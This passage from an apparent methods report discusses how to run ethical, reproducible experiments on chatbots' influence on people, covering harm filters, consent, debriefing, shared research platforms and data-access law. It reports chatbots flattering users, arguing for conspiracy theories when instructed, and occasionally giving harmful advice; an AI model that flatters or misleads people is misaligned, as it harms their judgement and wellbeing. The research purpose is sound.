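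Afterwards the researchers read the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o had written was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or 0.96%, would have received at least one such message. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could not find harmful messages that the filter had missed. Instructing GPT-4o to be careful did not detectably change how often it gave harmful advice, which is a good argument for a separate filter.

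The filter probably made the average result only slightly less realistic, since about 99% of participants would not have received a harmful message even without it. But ordinary users have no such filter. At the same rate, if a million people each had one conversation like this, nearly 10,000 would receive potentially harmful advice, and the study can't show how it would affect them.

Other precautions may have affected the results more. The researchers told participants to treat the advice with caution and gave them details of mental health support. For ethical reasons, they studied one short conversation in the general population and left out the intensive or crisis use that has caused the most serious concern, so the study excluded the people who might be hurt most.

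Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether averages hid harm to individuals. Between the first session and the follow-up two to three weeks later, roughly 6–8% of participants in each condition reported markedly worse depression or anxiety on short questionnaires. The rates were very similar among people who had only chatted about hobbies. Without that comparison group, an ethics committee might have blamed the advice for all of these cases, even though many people's mood worsens over a few weeks anyway.

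### Other people in the conversation

A participant who describes a quarrel to a chatbot also describes the other person involved, who has not consented to the study. If the affirming chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment kept any participants from making amends, a friend or sibling may have gone without an apology because of a study they didn't know about.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they deliberately infect volunteers, who could pass on the disease. Sen and colleagues describe two of their safeguards: monitoring volunteers so that the infection doesn't spread, and explaining when asking for consent that other people could be infected. Chatbot researchers could tell participants beforehand that the advice may be one-sided and that someone else could bear the consequences. They could also exclude quarrels involving violence and end every session with a fair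 account of the other person's position.

Sharing transcripts creates a second risk for the same people. Other scientists need the transcripts to check how a chatbot behaved, but a detailed story about a marriage can identify both spouses even without names. How much researchers can share depends on the topic. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, put all their conversations about conspiracy theories online, while Cheng and colleagues kept their conversations about personal conflicts private.

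*Cooperation in Online Conversations* promised participants privacy and published extracts only after the people who had written them approved. Asking for permission to publish is better done after the conversation than before it, because people then know what they have revealed. However, those who agree may have had milder conversations than those who refuse, and they can't consent on behalf of other people they mentioned, such as a spouse.

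Removing names may not be enough even when the text is already public. A British team anonymised posts from a Reddit forum about schizophrenia and published its analysis, but members objected to the lack of consent and worried that readers could still identify them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that the paper was retracted.

### Does debriefing undo the effect?

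Researchers often rely on debriefing to reverse an experiment's effects on participants, but few check that it works. Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research*, found that fewer than 30% of papers on misinformation reported any debriefing, and almost none tested whether it worked.

The best evidence from chatbots suggests that debriefing can reverse the effects of deception on participants' beliefs. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and their belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then revealed that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its specific false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. A second experiment with a less modified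 version of GPT-4o gave a similar result.

Participants gave these ratings straight after the correction, when they knew which answer the researchers considered right, so part of the fall could be a demand effect. Studies without chatbots have followed people for longer. In *Debriefing works*, participants who had seen fake news stories believed them less a week after a detailed debriefing. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led people to form false memories, and only a very small number still reported a false memory or belief three days after learning the truth. But 22 of the 123 participants did not answer the follow-up, and those who most resented the deception may have been among them.

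This may well not carry over to flattery. A second chatbot can use facts to refute an invented claim about aircraft trails, but facts can't show a participant that she was unkind to her brother. Just telling her that the chatbot was instructed to take her side may do little, since warnings about sycophancy barely reduced its influence in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues. A second conversation presenting the brother's side might do more. Researchers could test this by comparing debriefed participants with the control group a week later.

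Debriefing can also fail to reach participants or harm them. People who close the browser halfway through an online study leave without learning that they were deceived. According to guidance from Radford University, debriefing may be inappropriate if it would do more harm than the deception. A lonely participant who has felt understood for the first time in months may not benefit from learning that the chatbot was instructed to validate everyone.

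### Keeping some surprise with consent

Some questions can be studied without unsuspecting participants. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, so no member received a reply from a model. This method measures how convincing an argument looks, but not whether the person who wrote the post would have changed her mind.

Researchers could also ask for consent well in advance. Members of an opt-in panel might agree that a chatbot or an online account may try to influence them within the next six months, and that they will learn the details afterwards. Most will probably not be thinking about it when it happens. The University of Zurich already shares a registry of volunteers with ETH Zurich. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* explains that people give their consent by accepting the registry's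 terms when they sign up.

Broad consent is less informed than consent to a particular study, so it needs limits. Participants should be able to rule out topics such as bereavement or suicide, know the greatest risk they could face, and leave whenever they like. People who give broad consent may also be more trusting or more curious than those who don't, which would make the results harder to generalise.

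Researchers could use a panel to test the claim that consent makes a study unrealistic. Every member would have agreed to take part, but a randomly chosen half would be reminded of the experiment just before the chatbot approached them. If both halves responded alike, there would be little reason to keep such studies secret. If they didn't, the difference would show how much awareness changes the chatbot's effect.

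## How labs and academics could share experimental infrastructure

Academics could recruit a panel of volunteers on their own, but only OpenAI could randomly assign those volunteers to one of two versions of ChatGPT. And if OpenAI ran the experiment alone and found no harm, many people would doubt the result.

### What each side has

The company behind a chatbot controls the current model, its default instructions, the records of real conversations and which users get which version. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) used this kind of control to randomly assign visitors on 100 commercial websites to different sales chatbots or to none, over 153 days in 2026. All the chatbots had the same window, greeting, tools and instruction template, so comparing two of them isolated the effect of the model. The visitors had come to shop, and one of the main outcomes was revenue per visitor. Few survey experiments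 come close to this level of ecological validity, but only someone who runs the chatbot can do an experiment like this.

Academics have ethics committees, a habit of preregistering in public and no product to defend. Government institutes can provide funding. Hackenburg and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models from four companies in a contest between AI and human persuaders. They paid professional fundraisers £140 an hour and gave other persuaders per-conversation bonuses totalling about £28,000, calculated from the published averages. But the models ran in the researchers' own chat software and on the researchers' instructions, not in the apps that people use.

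### Tools that already exist

*DiSCoKit* (Banks, Stromer-Galley and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit that puts a live chatbot inside a questionnaire. Qualtrics, a widely used survey program, gives each participant an ID and randomly assigns a condition. When the participant reaches the chat page, Qualtrics passes the ID and condition to a program on the university's server. That program picks the hidden instructions for the condition, sends them to the model along with the conversation so far, and displays the reply. It also stores every message with the time, ID and condition.

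The model keeps no memory between messages, so researchers can change its instructions halfway through a conversation. For example, a chatbot could affirm a participant for four rounds and then start to challenge her, with ratings collected before and after the switch. Banks and colleagues warn that the model may not follow its instructions, so researchers need to check the stored conversations.

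*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) presents a similar module that works with three survey platforms and with both commercial and open-weight models. The researchers used it to rebuild the questionnaire from the 2024 conspiracy study, which had worked only in Qualtrics. The module has no built-in safety filter, so a team studying personal advice would have to add one, as Luettgau and colleagues did.

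Participants can also open the module's chat window link outside the survey, which can corrupt the data and run up costs. In the rebuilt conspiracy study, the link contains a label for the participant's condition, so a participant who inspected the page might find out which group she was in. Replacing the label with a neutral code would solve this. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a talking-avatar system that keeps the name of the condition out of both the web address and the screen.

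| Tool | How participants get a condition | What it records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiSCoKit | The survey program assigns it | Every message, with time, condition and active instructions | Ready-made code for survey programs other than Qualtrics |
| Simple Chat | The survey program assigns it | Whole conversations | Safety filter, cost tracking, limits on requests |
| Deliberate Lab | Researchers sort people into groups, at random or by their answers | Set-up, messages, survey answers and calls to the model | Long-term storage on Google's public version |
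| Carrier, as used for the donation study | Random assignment to an AI, a human or no adviser | Conversations and decisions | A published account of how the platform works |

*Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's free platform for live experiments with groups of people and chatbots. In the platform's first year of public access, 88 experimenters created 597 experiments, with 9,195 participant entries. About 27% of the experiments started as copies of earlier ones, which suggests researchers will share designs if copying is easy. In one study, 1,000 people in groups of four discussed a task and elected a leader. A researcher on that study estimated that programming it elsewhere would have taken at least two to three months.

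The developers also found that small details of a chat interface can change the treatment. Fast models dominated group conversations, so the developers added a setting that makes chatbots "type" at human speed. Speed could matter a lot for persuasion, because when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down and shortened its messages, it lost its lead over coached debaters. Pseudonyms such as "Anonymous Bear" sometimes prompted models to make puns, so the default instructions now tell them to ignore the names. Researchers can also edit a chatbot's instructions during a live session, which is useful for fixing errors but could give later participants a different treatment from the preregistered one.

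Google owns the platform, and the platform's administrators can view and delete all experiments on it. Google also deletes the data on its public version after six months to comply with European privacy law. A team testing whether Google's own models manipulate people might prefer to run a separate copy, which is possible because the code is public. At least two institutions already run one.

Maier and colleagues ran their donation experiment on Carrier, a new platform for conversations between people and AI or between two people. Live matching worked for most participants, but the researchers excluded 11 people without a partner and 15 with technical problems. The entry form also accepted donations of up to £100 when the prize was £97, and eight participants entered £100. The researchers capped those answers and got the same results. They published their data, analysis code and chatbot instructions,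 so other teams can check nearly everything except the platform.

Researchers keep building tools for chatbot experiments from scratch. They described at least nine between October 2025 and November 2026, some with features worth copying. *HARP* (2026) shows researchers how long participants pause and what they delete as they type. *Dyadic* (Markowitz, 2026) adds voice chats and lets researchers watch conversations live, while *ECHO* (Liu, Dinesh and Yu, 2026) combines chatbot sessions with web searches. Yet *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) developed its own discussion platform for an experiment in November 2026. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues argue that differences in chat interfaces make studies harder to compare.

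These tools mostly connect participants to a model through a company's developer interface, without the consumer app's default instructions and memory. The talking avatar is closer to a real product because it runs on a commercial voice service, but the provider can change the model or the usage limits without notice.

### The 2020 Meta election studies

The best precedent for a large collaboration comes from social media. Around the 2020 US election, outside academics and researchers at Meta ran experiments on users of the company's platforms, Facebook and Instagram. Facebook (2020) promised to preregister the studies, publish them in open-access journals, share de-identified data and ask participants for explicit consent. The company also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly.

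The experiments changed what people saw in their feeds and how much they engaged with it, but did not detectably change their political attitudes, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*. Wagner judged the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking" in a *Science* commentary quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. But he concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations, because the academics had only "independence by permission".

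One problem was access to data. Times Higher Education reports that the academics turned down temporary jobs at Meta to stay independent, so they never had the raw data. They had to rely on Meta's employees to extract it correctly.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner says that Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. This may have affected the first headlines, though it doesn't make the results wrong. A joint project on chatbots could avoid the problem by setting the order of publication before anyone sees the data.

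A less obvious weakness was that Facebook planned to release the preregistrations only when the studies were published. If a study was never published, outsiders would not see its plan, so they wouldn't know it was missing.

In *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, Munger (2025) raises a different objection, that precise estimates may not add up to broadly useful knowledge. Part of the argument, in Giglietto's summary, is that platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat the studies. Chatbots have the same problem, which makes it harder to follow Wagner's recommendation of longer preparation for such projects. A chatbot could be gone before a slow project begins, so the company would first have to promise to keep the model available. Wagner also recommends stronger protections for company employees so that they can reveal more about their platforms,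 which would be just as useful at an AI lab.

### Who chooses the question and who can publish

The table compares five ways of working together. It shows the usual pattern, which a contract can change.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | Who sees the raw data | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code and materials | Each academic team | That team | That team |
| Researcher access programme | Academics, within what the company will support | Academics, for their own participants | Academics, within the programme's terms |
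| Joint trial | Both | The company, and academics as far as agreed | Both |
| Fellowship inside a lab | Mostly the lab | The fellow, while employed | Mostly the lab |
| Government-run study | The institute | The institute | The institute |

Sharing code and materials takes few resources and requires nobody's permission, but it doesn't give anyone access to a real product. An access programme, in which a company offers free use of its models or some of its data, gives academics more access. But the company chooses whom to admit, and teams that hope to be admitted again may avoid awkward questions. Fellows can see much more, but usually as employees, a position the academics in the Meta project turned down.

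The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues had authors from both MIT and OpenAI. It reported that heavy users were more dependent on the chatbot, which is bad publicity for OpenAI, but readers can't know whether the company would have accepted a much worse result. In a government-run study, no company has a say over publication. But the institute running it still depends on companies for access to their products, and may have political reasons to prefer some questions to others.

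The most convincing arrangement would be a joint trial in which the company randomly assigns users to versions of its product and outside researchers do nearly everything else. The researchers would choose the question, preregister the study publicly and receive the raw data. The contract would guarantee publication whatever the result and limit the company to a short review for privacy and security. Companies have little reason to volunteer, since they would bear most of the risk of bad publicity, but they might agree if regulators or customers began to expect such trials.

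### A legal right to ChatGPT's data

European law can give researchers a right to data that they would otherwise need a company's permission to use. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks in the EU, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it then has to propose another way to provide the data.

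At least one chatbot now falls under this right. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold (Search Engine Journal, 2026). The company has until the end of December 2026 to comply (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

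It is less clear which conversations researchers will be able to study. The user figures cover search, but someone who tells ChatGPT about a quarrel with her sister may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission to settle many open questions only as it supervises the company. The Commission also designates services one at a time, so the decision gives researchers no right to data from chatbots it has not designated.

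Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them run experiments, and ordinary logs have no comparison group. It might therefore be most valuable to request the results of A/B tests that OpenAI has already run. If the company has randomly given some users a less flattering version of ChatGPT, the data could show how those users behaved afterwards without a new experiment. Whether regulators would approve such a request for ChatGPT is untested.

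### A shared system, part by part

A workable system would need six parts, which different organisations could run.

| Part | Who could pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Archived model snapshots | AI companies, with grants for replications | The cost of running old models, trade secrets |
| Common chat interface | Public research funders | Constant upkeep |
| Library of prompts and comparators | Small research grants | Misuse of persuasive prompts |
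| Standing panel of volunteers | Research funders and a fee per study | Payments to participants, fake participants |
| Registry of all results | Research funders and journals | Little reward for reporting null results |
| Secure rooms for transcripts | National data archives, and companies for their own logs | Privacy |

A company could keep an archive of snapshots of its old models and run each one for only, say, two four-week periods a year, so that several teams could share the cost. Researchers would send messages and receive replies without getting a copy of the model, which would protect trade secrets. The archive should also include the consumer app's default instructions and settings. If the company wanted to keep those secret, researchers could still test the complete product without reading them. GPT-4o is the obvious first candidate because so many experiments on personal advice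 used it.

Researchers could build the common interface on an existing tool. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) shows how to make experiments easy to share by putting a whole study into a single file that specifies the pages, random assignment, chatbots, timers and surveys. Another team could run the file or check it line by line. The file should name the exact model and state any artificial delays.

The harder part is maintenance. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues have already had to adapt their tool to models that reason before answering and to image uploads, and they hope volunteers will help with later updates. Slides published by the National Academies list easy-to-use research chatbots and agreement on best practice among the improvements that would come "with funding". In a shared tool, an error like the £100 entry form on Carrier would affect every study that used the same form, so the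 interface would need independent testing.

The library of prompts could start with those for Ibrahim and colleagues' three chatbots. The affirming, neutral and challenging versions had identical instructions on tone, formatting and style, and differed only in how they responded to participants' views. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is a good reason to agree on a few standard comparators.

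A shared comparator would also let researchers compare chatbots tested in different studies. Suppose one team finds that an affirming chatbot raises felt rightness by 0.5 points compared with the standard neutral one, and another finds that a critical chatbot lowers it by 0.6. If the two samples are similar, the affirming chatbot should score about 1.1 points above the critical one, even though nobody has compared them directly. The library's maintainers would have to retest its prompts on each major model release.

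A library of tested persuasion prompts could also help anyone planning a manipulative campaign. Neutral and mildly affirming prompts could be public, while the most persuasive ones would be available only to vetted researchers who apply. This would offer only limited protection, because one of the most effective strategies, telling the chatbot to provide a lot of information, is already public and easy to copy.

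A standing panel would let researchers follow people for much longer than most studies do. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) did this without a panel, by surveying participants in a five-week experiment from 2024 again a year later to see what predicted problematic use. Panel members could agree to such follow-ups when they join.

Researchers can already recruit large numbers of people quickly. Prolific advertises that it recruited more than 76,000 participants in nine weeks for a study of AI persuasion. This was apparently the British political experiments, in which many people took part more than once. But keeping people for weeks is expensive. At the $100 per person that Fang and colleagues paid, a four-week study with 5,000 panel members would cost $500,000 in payments alone.

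Panel members could also become less typical of the public, because after ten experiments with persuasive chatbots they may have learned to resist the chatbots or to guess what researchers want. The organisers could limit how many studies each member joins and compare experienced members with new ones. They could also verify identities by video call, which would make it harder for AI agents to pose as participants. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes the spread of inexpensive agents as a growing problem for online research.

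Even when experiments are preregistered, published effects can be exaggerated if teams publish only significant results. A registry of results would correct this. Suppose a chatbot truly changes an outcome by 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams test it with 200 people per group. The standard error is 0.1, so an estimate in the expected direction has to exceed about 0.2 to be significant. Only about one team in six would get such a result, and those teams' estimates would average about 0.25. If only those teams published, the effect would look two and a half times as large as it is.

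Researchers have little incentive to write up null results, and companies have even less incentive to report harmful ones. The organisers could require anyone who uses the archived models or the panel, including companies, to register the plan publicly at the start and post the main result within a year of finishing, in a table if not in a paper.

Conversations that are too private to publish could go into a secure room, where approved researchers would analyse them on a protected computer and take out only statistics that staff had checked. Paying the staff would be the main cost. The rooms would need strict rules about deleted text, because participants may not realise that a tool such as HARP can record what they typed and deleted before sending.

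*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, has a consent procedure that could be adapted for people who donate their own chats. Participants read their chats before choosing which to upload, and the researchers remove sensitive details before the upload and later delete the chats. The consent form warns that some text may remain, such as the participant's first message. This procedure gives donors much more control than an ordinary consent form does, but it gives no control to other people described in the chats.

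### Open-weight models as a fixed reference

Much of this system depends on the goodwill of companies, but open-weight models don't, because anyone can download the files and keep them unchanged. In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026), for instance, young people who look after a relative chatted about topics of their choice with Google's Gemma-3-27B or a version trained further for carers. Another team could run the same base model in ten years if it also kept the software settings, which can change the replies.

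Most people use ChatGPT, Gemini and other commercial apps rather than open-weight models. These apps have their own instructions, memory and style, so an experiment on an open-weight model can be perfectly repeatable and still provide little evidence about how the apps influence people.

Open-weight models could nevertheless help to explain why results change over time. Suppose researchers measure the effect of a commercial chatbot, $C$, and of an open-weight model, $O$, in 2026, then repeat both measurements in 2028 with the commercial product of that year. The change in the commercial product's effect has two parts:

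$$C_{28}-C_{26}=\left[(C_{28}-O_{28})-(C_{26}-O_{26})\right]+\left(O_{28}-O_{26}\right)$$

Because the open-weight model stays the same, the last term measures how much people's responses have changed. The part in square brackets measures how much the product has changed relative to that fixed reference. If the commercial effect rises from 10 points to 11 while the open-weight effect falls from 6 to 4, people have become 2 points harder to persuade and the product has become 3 points more persuasive. With data on the commercial product alone, researchers would see only a 1-point rise and could not detect either change.

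The calculation assumes that the researchers recruit similar people both times and any growing wariness reduces both effects by the same number of points. If wariness instead cuts every effect by a third, the more persuasive product would lose more points than the open-weight model, and the calculation would understate how much the product had improved. Testing several open-weight models of different strengths would show which assumption fits better.
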